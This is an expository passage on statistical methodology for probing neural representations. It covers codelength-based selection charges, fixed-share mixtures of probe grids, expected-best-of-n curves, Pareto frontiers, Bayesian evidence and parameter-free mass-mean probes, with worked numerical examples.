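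A search can shorten a code by thousands of bits, while encoding the chosen setting adds almost nothing to the total. A small charge for that choice is therefore no evidence that the setting is unimportant.

On Voita and Titov's smallest task, with 6,851 training labels, the online code took 8.8 kbits for layer 1 and 8.6 kbits for layer 2. A search over 4,096 settings would add 12 bits to either code, much less than the roughly 200-bit gap between the layers. The added bits are more likely to change the result of a comparison when there are a few hundred labels or fewer. Brzezinka's test of whether language models recognise famous names had only 84 labels, so a choice among 32 layers would use 5 of the 84 bits available.

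### What researchers count

Researchers disagree about which choices belong in the codelength. Blier and Ollivier leave the hyperparameters out of their reported codelengths, which is reasonable for their large datasets. If Alice sent ten hyperparameters at 8 bits each, the extra 80 bits would lengthen their best code for the 60,000 MNIST labels by 2%. At 32 bits each, the hyperparameters would lengthen the MNIST code by 8% and the best CIFAR-10 code by 0.7%. In the example with 200 labels, even 80 bits would exceed the whole saving from A's probe.

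Blier and Ollivier's theorem about random labels is stricter about hyperparameters than their table is. In the theorem, a code is a complete program that outputs the labels, so any hyperparameters written into the program count towards its length.

Bornschein, Li and Rannen-Triki (2024), in *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning*, count the choice of settings in the total code length, L(D) = L(M) + L(D|M), where D is the data and M is everything needed to make the predictions. M includes the architecture, the initial weights, the optimiser and its hyperparameters, and any changes made to the training data. They suggest using the combined length of the program's source code and all the software it needs to run as an upper limit on L(M).

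They leave L(M) out of their comparisons because their methods differ by only a few lines of code. Their main dataset had about 37 million images, each with a location to predict, and for one comparison they ran 250 experiments per method. Identifying one of those 250 experiments takes 8 bits, which is negligible across 37 million labels. They add that researchers should count L(M) when comparing very different approaches, which in probing could include a linear probe and one that needs several pages of code.

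Yang and colleagues don't count these choices, because they assume that Alice and Bob share them from the start. This suits their main experiment, in which they trained 540 networks with different settings on CIFAR-10 and measured how closely a quantity based on the online code tracked each network's performance on new data. They used all 540 results, so they didn't have to encode which network was best.

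Their theoretical guarantee could still cover a selected network. It builds on a theorem by Blum and Langford, which assigns a weight to every possible description before the data are randomly split into training and test sets. The theorem multiplies the permitted chance of failure by that weight, as in a Bonferroni correction with unequal thresholds. Someone who chose one of the 540 networks by its result could therefore include the choice in the description, which would make it 9.1 bits longer.

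Arora and Zhang tried to count all the bits needed to tell an expert how to reproduce the training of two large image classifiers. They counted English text at either 1 bit per character or 10 bits per word, used 8 bits for a constant in a formula, and converted equations and architectures into graphs. Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training, took about 100 bits. The table shows their totals for ResNet-152, a 152-layer classifier whose training procedure came partly from AlexNet, an earlier classifier.

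| Counting English text | Expert already knows AlexNet's methods | Expert doesn't know them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per character | 426 bits | 729 bits |
| 10 bits per word | 556 bits | 1,032 bits |

ResNet-152 had an error of 4.49% on the 50,000 images used to test it. Arora and Zhang's upper limit on its true error was 7.39% with the shortest description and 9.49% with the longest. Different reasonable decisions about what to count more than doubled the description's length and raised the limit by 2.1 percentage points.

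A similar count for a probe would give more bits than a menu does. "Linear probe, layer 14, mean pooling, C = 0.1" has 45 characters and would take about 45 bits at one bit per character, while naming the same setting on a menu of 384 takes 8.6 bits. The menu takes fewer bits because Alice and Bob have already ruled out everything else she might have written. A description in words, however, can cover a design that isn't on the menu.

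### Searches that respond to earlier results

The earlier search for a tense probe ended after six runs, but its size was hard to state because each result influenced what the researcher did next. The selection charge avoids this problem if, before Alice saw any results, she and Bob gave weights to every setting she might reach.

Suppose a researcher chose the tense probe from 768 settings, covering every combination of 32 layers, 4 pooling rules, 3 penalties and 2 architectures. Bob needs to know only the final setting, not the earlier runs, and naming it takes 9.6 bits. The proof for random labels limits the chance that any of the 768 settings, tried or not, saves too many bits. The order in which a person or an automated search tried them can't raise that chance.

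The charge would be log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits, if the researcher had listed the six settings before seeing any scores. But the scores influenced which settings the researcher tried, so even though there were only six runs, the charge also has to cover the settings that different scores would have led to.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, study the same difficulty for reused test sets and give hyperparameter tuning as a prominent example. They count the possible histories of a search instead of the available settings. If k bits can describe all the results a researcher has seen, there are at most 2^k possible histories. If the analysis that each history leads to would give a misleading result on fresh data with probability at most β, then the chance of a misleading result on the reused data is at most 2^k × β.

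By this count, the number of bits charged for a search depends on how much the researcher learns from each run. An accuracy measured on 500 examples has 501 possible values, so each score reveals up to 9 bits, and six scores reveal up to 54. Counting the choice among all 768 settings on the menu instead gives 9.6 bits, which is a much better guarantee. If the researcher learned only whether each run had beaten the best so far, six runs would reveal at most 6 bits, fewer than the 9.6 for the menu.

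The history of a longer search can also be described in few bits if improvements are rare. With 100 runs and at most five improvements, there are about 79 million possible sequences of yes-or-no answers. Describing one takes about 26 bits, compared with 100 bits if any number of runs could be improvements. Dwork and colleagues use this principle in SparseValidate, a procedure that answers yes-or-no questions about the test set and relies on one of the answers being rare.

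Counting histories is useful when a search creates options that weren't listed in advance. Suppose the labels are 500 coin flips and a researcher scores 100 probes that guess at random. The best will score about 56%. If the researcher then reverses the predictions of every probe that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 100 on each example, the vote will score about 64% on the same labels, but its accuracy on new labels will still be 50%.

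The vote does so well because it uses all the scores. There are 2^100 ways to choose which probes to reverse, so specifying the vote takes 100 bits, whereas specifying one of the original probes takes 6.6. Arora and Zhang describe the same contrast for t models and a test set of N examples. The largest error in the test scores grows in proportion to √(log t / N) if researchers design every model before using the test set, but in the worst case it grows in proportion to √(t/N) if they use earlier scores to design later models.

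Alice and Bob could cover even newly invented designs by assigning weights to complete programs. They would agree on a programming language and charge each design for the length of its compressed code. This would apply to the automated search by Kramár and colleagues, whose 2,500 probe designs were new programs rather than choices from a fixed list. The winner's charge would depend on the length of its program, not on how many other designs the search had tried. That charge could be thousands of bits, so the method would be practical only with a great many labels.

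### Choices the charge doesn't cover

The guarantee depends on when Alice and Bob fixed the menu, which readers usually can't check. If the researcher in the 200-label example had tried 4,096 settings but later described a menu of 16, the charge would fall from 12 bits to 4. A's complete code would then take 154 bits, fewer than B's 158. Bob could decode the message with either menu, so readers can't tell from the codelength that the researcher chose the smaller one after seeing the results.

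Arora and Zhang deal with this by imagining an expert who, like Rip van Winkle, fell asleep when the test set was created and knows only what had been discovered by then. A researcher can refer to an older technique by name but has to describe a newer one in full, because it may have become popular partly by doing well on that test set. So batch normalisation took 100 bits to describe, even though every specialist now knows it.

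It can be hard to decide what such an expert would know. AlexNet's designers developed it on an earlier version of the image dataset and submitted their paper before the 2012 competition began, so Arora and Zhang argue that its methods may be independent of the 2012 data. Accepting that argument shortens the description of ResNet-152 by 303 bits, if each character of English counts as one bit. In probing, Voita and Titov took their default probe from Hewitt and Liang, who had already used it on the same part-of-speech data. This can't have changed the codelengths much, because the dataset has almost a million labels, but an inherited default could matter on a dataset of 200.

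The charge is also a poor measure of how much work went into a search. Doubling the menu always adds one bit, whether each run takes a second or a week. Going from 4,096 settings to about four million adds only 10 bits, but trying them all takes over a thousand times as much computing. The charge would be the same for a specialist who spends a month choosing a good setting by hand and a beginner who happens to pick the same one from the menu.

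The researcher's definition of the problem can leave some choices out of the code. If the representations Bob already has are the vectors from layer 14, the code doesn't need to specify the layer. In the 200-label example, leaving out the choice among 32 layers reduces the number of settings to 128 and the charge to 7 bits. A's code then takes 157 bits instead of 162, which makes it one bit shorter than B's.

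Whether to count the choice of layer depends on the claim. If the researcher says that language model A represents a property better than model B, and chose A's layer by its result, the total should include the five bits for that choice. It shouldn't include them if the question was about layer 14 from the beginning.

The same charge applies to the choice of dataset. Suppose a researcher tests 20 properties and reports only the one with the largest saving. By the earlier argument, the chance that at least one of 20 sets of random labels gives a saving of d bits is up to 20 times the chance for a single set. Charging an extra 4.3 bits would restore the guarantee, but a reader who sees only one property has no reason to add them.

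## Coding with a whole grid of probes at once

The codelength includes a selection charge because Alice picks one setting and has to tell Bob which. If they use every setting on the menu together, she doesn't have to tell him. Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023) used this idea to compare representations in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*. They train a probe for every combination of architecture and hyperparameters, have all of them predict each label, and mix the predictions, giving more weight to probes that have predicted well so far. A representation's score is the codelength of the labels under these mixed predictions.

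### Mixing the predictions

Each setting k on the menu has a starting weight w(k), and the weights add up to 1. Its probe learns from the labels Bob already has and predicts the next one, as in the online code. If L_k is the codelength under setting k alone, the setting gives the whole sequence of labels a probability of 2^(−L_k). The Bayesian mixture code averages these probabilities:

L_mix = −log₂ Σ w(k) 2^(−L_k), summed over all K settings

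No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. For every setting k, therefore:

L_mix ≤ −log₂ [w(k) 2^(−L_k)] = L_k − log₂ w(k)

The mixture's code is therefore longer than the best setting's code by at most the number of bits needed to specify that setting. It can't be shorter than the best setting's code, because an average of probabilities can't exceed the largest of them. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, point out that both limits hold for any data.

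Alice and Bob can calculate the mixture one label at a time. Suppose two probes start with equal weights and the first two prompts are both safe. Probe A gives "safe" a probability of 3/4 each time, and probe B gives it 1/4. The mixed probability of the first label is 1/2, so encoding that label takes 1 bit. They then multiply each probe's weight by the probability it gave to the correct label and rescale, so the weights become 3/4 and 1/4. The mixed probability of the second label is 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8, so encoding it takes 0.68 bits. The total is 1.68 bits, compared with 0.83 for A alone and 1.83 for A plus one bit to identify it as the chosen probe.

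The mixture saves the most bits when many settings do well. If the 40 closely spaced penalties from the earlier example behave like five groups of eight identical ones, the mixture's code is at most 2.3 bits longer than the best penalty's, instead of 5.3, because the weights of the eight identical penalties add up. In the earlier comparison on 200 labels, representation A's best setting took 150 bits, but the 12 bits for choosing among 4,096 settings brought the total to 162, more than B's 158. If 64 of those settings had each taken 150 bits, the mixture would have taken at most 156, and A's code would have been shorter than B's.

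Using a mixture doesn't weaken the protection against luck. The mixture is a single code that Alice and Bob fix before she looks at the labels, so if the labels are coin flips, its chance of saving d bits is at most 2^−d, the same bound as for any one setting.

### Why the best setting changes

A Bayesian mixture does almost as well as the best single setting for the whole dataset, but the best setting may change as the number of examples grows. A small or strongly regularised probe often predicts better at first, until a larger one overtakes it.

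Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, call the resulting delay the catch-up phenomenon. They encoded the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* with two models, one predicting each character from the previous one and the other from the previous two. The simpler model did better for about the first 100,000 characters, gaining a lead of roughly 40,000 bits. The second model predicted better from then on, but its total codelength did not fall below the simpler model's until about character 310,000. A Bayesian mixture weights models by their totals, so its predictions stayed close to the simpler model's until that point, and it used about 40,000 more bits than switching models at character 100,000 would have.

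Neural networks show the same delay. After about 1,000 images, Blier and Ollivier's best network for CIFAR-10 encoded new labels in fewer bits than were needed without a network, but the cumulative total was not lower until 5,000 images.

Switching between settings avoids the delay. Suppose setting A needs 0.6 bits per label throughout, while setting B needs 1 bit for each of the first 100 labels and 0.4 bits for each label after that. For 1,000 labels, A takes 600 bits, B takes 460, and an equal mixture takes at most 461. Using A for the first 100 labels and B for the rest takes only 420. B's probe still trains on the first 100 labels while A makes the predictions, so B needs only 0.4 bits per label from the switch onward. Alice could tell Bob this plan in about 12 bits, one for each of the two settings and ten for the position of the switch, for a total of 432.

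### Fixed share, step by step

Alice doesn't have to pick a plan either, since she and Bob can mix all possible plans. With K settings and N labels there are K^N of them, far too many to list, but an algorithm called fixed share, published by Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth in 1998, gives the mixture without listing them. Li and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. Give each of the K settings a weight of 1/K.
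2. Before label t, take a share αₜ of every setting's weight, and divide the collected weight equally among all K settings.
3. Average the probes' predictions using these weights. If the average gives the correct label a probability of q, sending it takes −log₂ q bits.
4. Multiply each setting's weight by the probability its probe gave to the correct label, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
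5. Train every probe further on the new label and a sample of earlier ones, then return to step 2 for the next label.

Li and colleagues set αₜ = (m−1)/t, where m is the number of segments they allow for, each with its own setting. For their main experiments they used m = 11, so the share is 10/t. (That is more than 1 for the first nine labels, where it has to be capped.)

Without step 2, this is the Bayesian mixture. Step 2 keeps any setting's weight from shrinking almost to zero. With 4,608 settings and m = 11, the share at label 1,000 is 1%, so every setting gets at least 0.01/4,608 of the total weight, or about one part in 460,000. A setting that starts to predict better than the leader can therefore overtake it after gaining about 19 bits, however far behind its total is. By label 100,000, the share has fallen to 0.01%, and a setting must gain about 25 bits to overtake the leader.

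The calculation is fast. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) gives a similar algorithm and shows that the computation for each label grows only in proportion to the number of models. When Li and colleagues compared ways of mixing probes on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the Bayesian mixture needed far more bits than fixed share.

### The cost of 4,608 probes

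Li and colleagues' main tests used VTAB, a set of 19 image-classification datasets. The probes had eight architectures, one linear and the others with one to seven hidden layers. For each architecture, the grid had four amounts of retraining on earlier examples, four learning rates, three momentum values, four strengths of weight decay and three rates of averaging the probe's weights over time. That makes 4 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 576 hyperparameter settings and K = 576 × 8 = 4,608 probes.

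For the most that switching can add to the best plan with m segments, Li and colleagues give:

m log₂ K + (m−1) log₂(N/(m−1))

The first part covers which setting each segment uses, and the second covers the positions of the switches. With 11 segments, the first part is 11 × 12.17 = 134 bits. The smallest dataset, Flowers102, has 2,040 examples, so the second part is 10 × log₂ 204 = 77 bits and the total is 211 bits. The two largest datasets have 663,552 examples each, which gives 160 bits for the switches and a total of 294 bits.

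Those figures are somewhat too low to serve as guarantees. In Koolen and de Rooij's analysis, the formula's second part is a lower limit on the code length that switching adds, even for someone who knows the best constant switching rate in advance. The full bound is about 14 bits higher. Li and colleagues used a falling rate instead, and Koolen and de Rooij's bound for a nearly identical rate is higher still. The table also includes Veness and colleagues' bound for a rate of 1/t. The figures in brackets are nats per example.

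| Bound for 11 segments | 2,040 examples | 663,552 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' formula | 211 bits (0.07) | 294 bits (0.0003) |
| Rate falling roughly as 10/t | 335 bits (0.11) | 502 bits (0.0005) |
| Rate of 1/t | 255 bits (0.09) | 347 bits (0.0004) |

All of these are worst cases, and the actual number of extra bits is lower if the switches come early or several settings do equally well. But if one setting is best throughout, the switching rate in the second row can add as many as 137 bits to that setting's code on Flowers102, while a Bayesian mixture adds at most 12.

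On Flowers102, this overhead is about as large as some of the differences between encoders, the networks that produce the representations. The six encoders in the main comparison had codelengths of 0.94, 1.06, 1.17, 1.23, 1.30 and 1.64 per example, and the smallest gaps between neighbouring values are 0.06 and 0.07. On the largest datasets, the overhead is too small to show in codelengths rounded to two decimal places. Every encoder uses the same grid, so they all share part of the overhead. It affects a comparison only to the extent that switching or finding good settings adds more bits for one encoder than for another.

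The table of these codelengths doesn't give a unit, but it is almost certainly nats. The table lists 1.12 per example for a supervised ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, or 56,000 for 50,000 examples. This matches the total of 55,906 that Li and colleagues report elsewhere, so the two figures have the same unit. Their graphs of cumulative loss are in nats. If the table were in bits, the 211-bit overhead on Flowers102 would be 0.10 per example and would exceed the two smallest gaps more clearly.

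### Six encoders on 19 datasets

The six encoders were three versions each of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT/B16, a vision transformer. All six were pretrained on ImageNet, but with different objectives. The supervised versions learned from labels, and the others from unlabelled images. Li and colleagues ranked the encoders on each dataset. The table shows each encoder's average rank, with its overall place in brackets.

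| Encoder | Codelength | Best multi-layer probe, accuracy | Linear probe, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO (ViT/B16) | 1.89 (1) | 1.84 (1) | 2.26 (1) |
| BYOL (ResNet-50) | 2.53 (2) | 2.63 (2) | 2.37 (2) |
| MAE (ViT/B16) | 3.79 (3) | 3.24 (3) | 3.84 (4) |
| Supervised (ViT/B16) | 4.16 (4) | 4.21 (4) | 4.18 (5) |
| SimCLR (ResNet-50) | 4.21 (5) | 4.63 (6) | 4.53 (6) |
| Supervised (ResNet-50) | 4.42 (6) | 4.45 (5) | 3.82 (3) |

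The supervised ResNet-50 ranked third with a linear probe, fifth with the best multi-layer probe and sixth by codelength. Li and colleagues take such changes as a reason to combine many probes in one score. But the changes are small. By their test, two average ranks must be at least 1.894 apart to differ significantly, and the encoders in third to sixth place by codelength are only 0.63 apart. The test also doesn't support their statement that BYOL does better than SimCLR on ResNet-50, since those ranks differ by 1.68. DINO's lead over each of the last four encoders does reach the threshold, though only barely for MAE.

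For the accuracy columns, Li and colleagues searched 48 hyperparameter settings per architecture, compared with 576 for codelength, and trained the probes in batches of 1,024 examples instead of 32. Codelength also counts how well a probe predicts when it has seen few examples, which final accuracy leaves out. The table doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the changes in rank.

The weights in the mixture show which probes suited each dataset. For the supervised ResNet-50, probes with one hidden layer most often had the highest weight on all seven datasets of natural images. Probes with two to four hidden layers most often had the highest weight on the eight "structured" datasets, whose tasks include counting objects and estimating distances. The weights are useful because the codelength alone doesn't show whether a simple probe could have read the property.

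Li and colleagues also tested whether the order of the examples matters. They encoded the CIFAR-100 labels in five different orders with the supervised ResNet-50's representations. The codelength was 55,906 nats with a standard deviation of 134, while the encoders ranked just above and below it scored 50,969 and 60,549. Order clearly didn't affect this encoder's rank, but the test covered only one encoder on a dataset of 50,000 examples. On Flowers102, which is much smaller, the same standard deviation would be 0.07 nats per example, as large as the smaller gaps between encoders.

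### Choices outside the mixture

Li and colleagues chose m to minimise the overall codelength, which gave 11 for VTAB and 2 for ImageNet, but did not include the bits needed to encode this choice. Including them would have added little, since encoding one of 16 values takes 4 bits. Koolen and de Rooij describe an alternative that learns the switching rate from the data and adds at most 7 bits for 2,040 examples and 11 bits for 663,552, compared with the best constant rate. Its running time grows with the square of the number of examples, though faster approximations exist.

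The grid is a more important choice, because the mixture can't use a setting that isn't on it. As with any shared grid, the result can be unfair to an encoder whose best learning rate lies outside the range. Li and colleagues chose the grid themselves, and a reader can't tell from the codelengths whether earlier runs influenced it. They also fixed some choices for all probes, including the optimiser and the batch size.

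Doubling the number of settings in the grid adds only one bit per segment to the bound, or 11 bits with 11 segments, so a researcher has little reason to leave out a setting that might help. The main drawback is that computing time also doubles.

Even the original grid requires 4,608 × 19 = 87,552 training runs for each encoder, or about 525,000 for the six in the table. Each run takes fairly little compute because the probes are small and the encoders stay frozen. Li and colleagues also update each probe continually on new examples and a sample of old ones, instead of retraining it from scratch for every block of labels. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) found in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* that this method compares well with block-wise training for the compute it needs.

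To try different switching rules without repeating this work, Li and colleagues trained all the probes first, saved every probe's loss on every example, and calculated the mixtures afterwards. For one encoder on one of the largest datasets, that is about three billion numbers.

### What the guarantee assumes

Li and colleagues prove a limit on the gap between their codelength and an ideal one, which the best plan would achieve using the probe weights that best fit all the data in hindsight. The limit has one part for switching and another for learning the weights, and the second part grows in proportion to log N. The proof assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, that the probes belong to the exponential family (a class of mathematically convenient statistical models), and that training finds the weights that make the labels seen so far most probable. Li and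 colleagues acknowledge that neural networks aren't in the exponential family and that the usual way of training them doesn't find those weights.

The part about the hyperparameter search needs none of these assumptions, because Koolen and de Rooij's bounds on switching hold for any sequence of labels and any set of predictors, however they arrive at their predictions. The mixture therefore stays within a known number of bits of the best plan for the probes the researchers trained, though the bounds don't show that those probes were any good.

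Later studies have used the online code for other purposes. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino et al., 2025) shows that the usual training loss of models that predict the next item in a sequence is equivalent to an online codelength. Donoway and colleagues apply the code to fine-tuning, partly because it needs no separate penalty for model complexity. Neither study mixes a grid of probes, and researchers who tune probes for language models, such as Wiryadi or Kramár and colleagues, still select the single best-scoring probe.

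## Reporting the search or removing the choice

A selection charge requires a result in bits, and a mixture requires every probe on the grid to predict every label. Researchers who report accuracy or AUROC from an ordinary search can instead publish more of the search, or plan the study so that they have fewer choices to make. Each method addresses only some of the distortions described so far.

### The expected best of n trials

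A search over 50 settings produces 50 scores, but most papers report only the highest. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) use all the scores to estimate the best score a smaller search would have found. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) had already defined the same quantity for repeated runs of one architecture.

Suppose a researcher tries B settings at random and sorts their validation scores from v₁, the lowest, to v_B, the highest. If someone draws n of these scores at random, with repeats allowed, all n are at or below vᵢ with probability (i/B)ⁿ. The highest is therefore vᵢ with probability (i/B)ⁿ − ((i−1)/B)ⁿ, and the expected best score is:

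Eₙ = Σ vᵢ [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i−1)/B)ⁿ], summed over i = 1 to B

(One step in the 2019 paper divides by n where it should divide by B. The formula here follows Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*.)

For example, suppose five random settings have validation accuracies of 78, 81, 83, 84 and 88%. With n = 2, their weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, so the expected best accuracy is 84.6%. The table gives the results for every n and for two variations.

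| Trials (n) | Expected best validation accuracy | Same, without repeats | Expected test accuracy of the chosen setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 82.0 |
| 2 | 84.6 | 85.1 | 83.2 |
| 3 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 86.2 | 87.2 | 84.0 |
| 5 | 86.6 | 88.0 | 84.1 |

The third column uses a correction from *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), in which Tang, Lee and colleagues proved that the original formula is too low on average for n above 1. The original formula allows repeats, so five draws from five scores miss the best one 33% of the time. Drawing without repeats removes this bias but makes the estimate more variable. When Dodge and colleagues simulated searches of 15 to 30 trials for two text classifiers, the unbiased version picked the worse classifier more often than the original did. Tang and colleagues found a case in which the original formula's bias reversed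 a ranking, so neither version is always safer. Readers can calculate both if the researcher publishes all B scores.

The curve is most useful for comparing searches of different sizes. In the earlier example of two equally good representations, the one tuned over 30 settings scored 2.4 points higher on average than the one tuned over three. If the researcher reads both curves at n = 3, the expected difference is about zero. In the 2019 paper, Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each for logistic regression and a small neural network on a sentiment task. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for searches of fewer than ten trials, and the neural network for larger ones. A trial took 39 seconds for the network and 1.6 for logistic regression, so if the two were compared at equal time, logistic regression would stay ahead up to a much larger search budget.

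The curve doesn't remove selection bias, because it consists of best validation scores. With 100 equally good settings, a true accuracy of 75% and 500 validation examples, it would rise from 75% to about 80% from noise alone. The last column of the table avoids this by applying the same weights to test accuracies, assumed here to be 79, 80, 82, 85 and 84% for the five settings in the same order. More trials then raise the expected accuracy only if they lead to settings that do better on the test data.

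The formula also assumes that the researcher drew the settings at random. A complete grid works too, since the curve then describes random draws from the grid. The six-run search for a tense probe doesn't meet this assumption, because each result influenced the next choice. The curve also depends on the set of settings the researcher draws from. If a researcher doubles that set by adding useless settings, about half the draws are wasted, so a search needs roughly twice as many trials to do as well.

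With few trials, the curve is uncertain. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, compared two samples of 25 trials from the same pair of searches and found that one model overtook the other in only one of the samples. The bootstrap, a common method that resamples the observed scores to get an interval, works badly here because the sample rarely contains the best possible score. In Tang and colleagues' simulations with 50 trials, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time for n = 20.

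Lourie and colleagues start from F(y), the probability that a single trial scores at most y. The best of n trials scores at most y with probability F(y)ⁿ, so limits on F give limits on the whole curve. They recommend plotting the median best score. For ten trials, this is the score that 93.3% of single trials fall below, since 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5. For 25 trials, it is the score that 97.3% fall below, which is hard to estimate from only 25 observations. As a rough rule, they call the evidence for a difference strong if the two models' confidence bands don't overlap over a substantial part of the curve, and weak if only one band excludes the other model's estimated curve.

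### Plotting accuracy against complexity

A curve over trials doesn't show whether the search gained accuracy by finding a more complex probe. *Pareto Probing* plots each probe's accuracy against its complexity. The probes for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate form the Pareto frontier. The area under this frontier, called the hypervolume, summarises a representation in one number.

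Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1, and the frontier for representation A has accuracies of 60% at complexity 0.1, 80% at 0.4 and 85% at 0.9. The hypervolume is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.665. If B has 70%, 75% and 90% at the same points, its hypervolume is 0.675. B leads by five points if a report gives only the best probe's accuracy, but A leads by five if complexity is capped at 0.4. The hypervolume alone doesn't show that the lead depends on the complexity limit, and the researchers advise against publishing it without the curve.

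They measured complexity in several ways, and the results depended on which one they used. For linear probes, one measure was the nuclear norm, which reflects the size of the weight matrix. For each language, task and representation, they trained 50 probes with different penalties on this norm and 50 with limits on the matrix's rank. On part-of-speech labels in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and a one-hot representation, which only identifies the word, beat BERT at every value of the norm.

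That result partly reflects the task, since looking up each word's tag in a dictionary built from the training data was already 83 to 87% accurate in those languages. The norm may also have favoured the one-hot representation. The researchers trained its word vectors together with the probe but penalised only the probe's weights, so larger vectors could have made up for smaller weights. Like a shared penalty, the norm favours representations with larger activations.

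Their other measures avoid this problem by testing how well a probe can memorise. They shuffled the labels across individual words and measured accuracy on the training data, where memorising helps. For each combination, they trained 50 probes with between zero and five hidden layers. On part-of-speech labels, probes that were poor at memorising did as well as those that were good at it. The representations differed more clearly when probes had to reconstruct the grammatical structure of whole sentences. In English, BERT's hypervolume was 0.57 and fastText's was 0.40. BERT also scored higher in three of the other four languages, but in Marathi fastText scored 0.27 and BERT 0.25.

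Ferreira and colleagues built similar plots into Probe-Ably, their probing software, which trains probes with many settings and plots accuracy and selectivity against probe complexity. They recommend comparing trends instead of single scores, and trusting a difference between representations more if it holds across a range of complexities. They also advise comparing representations of the same size, because a smaller one may reach its best accuracy with a simpler probe. They demonstrated the software with 50 runs of linear probes on the layers of BERT.

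By default, Probe-Ably assigns random labels to the examples, so a researcher who wants to control for word identity has to supply word-based control labels.

Plotting a frontier of score against probe complexity makes it harder to pass off a powerful probe's score as a simple probe's. But each point is the best of several runs, so selection bias remains unless the researcher picks the frontier on validation data and plots test scores. The complexity axis doesn't include the layer or the pooling rule, so the plot still doesn't show a search over them.

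### Averaging over the probe's weights

Immer and colleagues' search for the highest evidence takes complexity into account without a separate axis. For a probe specification P, which includes the architecture and the strength of weight decay, the evidence is:

p(labels | representations, P) = ∫ p(labels | representations, θ) p(θ | P) dθ

Here θ is the probe's weights, and p(θ | P) is their prior. Ordinary probing scores a probe by its best weights. The evidence averages the likelihood over all weights under the prior, which penalises a flexible probe for the many other labellings it could have fitted.

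Ten binary labels can form 1,024 sequences. Suppose one probe spreads its probability evenly over four of them, including the correct one, and another spreads it evenly over all 1,024. Both probes can fit the labels perfectly with some setting of their weights, but the evidence is 1/4 for the first and 1/1,024 for the second, which correspond to code lengths of 2 and 10 bits. If the correct sequence were not among the four, the first probe's evidence would be zero.

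Immer and colleagues compared linear probes with probes that had one or two hidden layers. During training, they adjusted the weight decay to raise the evidence, which is the probability of the labels averaged over the prior distribution of the probe's weights. This needs no validation set, because the average already penalises overfitting. On German part-of-speech labels, even a linear probe on BERT overfitted when the weight decay was too weak, and its evidence fell.

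For tasks about words and grammatical links, the best probe usually had a hidden layer, except with random representations, which did best with linear probes. FastText had higher evidence than BERT for verb tense and for all the Turkish tasks about single words. BERT was better at labelling grammatical links in every language, and at grammatical case in every language except Turkish. On two of the four sentence tasks, linear probes did best for every representation, but the evidence was only slightly better than for random vectors. The researchers suggest that these probes mostly ignored the representation and predicted the most common label.

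Maximising the evidence still means choosing hyperparameters, and those choices take bits to describe. Naming one of three architectures takes 1.6 bits. A probe with two hidden layers has six weight-decay strengths, one for each set of weights or biases. By the earlier rule of ½ log₂ n bits per parameter, these take about 40 bits with 10,000 labels, which is negligible in most comparisons on a dataset of this size. But Immer and colleagues also tried a separate strength for every weight, to see which weights a linear probe needs. A probe that maps 768 activations to 15 labels has 11,520 weights, so the bits needed to specify their strengths could no longer be ignored.

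Averaging over the specifications as well, with weights fixed in advance, would replace the choice among them with the Bayesian mixture described in the previous section. It still wouldn't cover the width (100 units), the learning rate (0.1) or the number of passes through the data (500), which Immer and colleagues set by hand. They also had to approximate the integral, and the approximation may be better for some representations than for others.

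### Probes with nothing to tune

The mass-mean probe in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, mentioned earlier as having no training settings, is the difference between the average activations of the two classes:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The score for a new activation vector x is θ·x. The probe has no learning rate, penalty, stopping rule or seed, so the same data always give the same probe. Multiplying all activations by a constant k multiplies every score by k², which doesn't change the ranking or the AUROC. The probe therefore avoids the unfair comparisons that a fixed penalty or learning rate causes between representations of different scales. Rescaling individual dimensions can still change the ranking, so researchers still have to choose whether to standardise the features.

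The researchers chose among the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B by cross-validation on the training data, taking the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. This was layer 12 for deception, layer 20 for recognising high-stakes situations and layer 19 for sycophancy. For deception, the choice hardly mattered on the training data, since every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996. Because they chose the layers on training data, the search didn't inflate the scores on their separate evaluation sets.

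Pooling mattered more, and the better rule differed between behaviours. On held-out sycophancy data about arithmetic, the mass-mean probe on the last token did best of five probes, with an AUROC of 0.879, and the two probes that averaged over tokens came last. On high-stakes conversations, averaging did better than using the last token (0.737 against about 0.69 for mass-mean probes). A researcher who used these results to pick the better rule for each behaviour would be tuning on the test data, even with a probe that has nothing to train.

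A probe without settings can also gain an unfair advantage over one that has them. The researchers used the mass-mean probe to choose the layer for every probe in the comparison, including logistic regression. They acknowledge that this slightly favours mass-mean. Choosing a layer separately for each probe, from the same 32 layers and using the same data, would be fairer.

### Deciding before the runs

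A researcher who can't avoid a search can at least fix its rules first. Before their main probe search in the seizure-detection study, Johny and Sankoorikal fixed the 30-setting grid described earlier and the rules for using it. Training stopped after 20 passes without an improvement of more than 0.0001 in validation AUROC. They selected the setting with the highest validation AUROC, breaking ties in favor of the smaller learning rate and then the smaller weight decay, and calculated test scores only after the selection.

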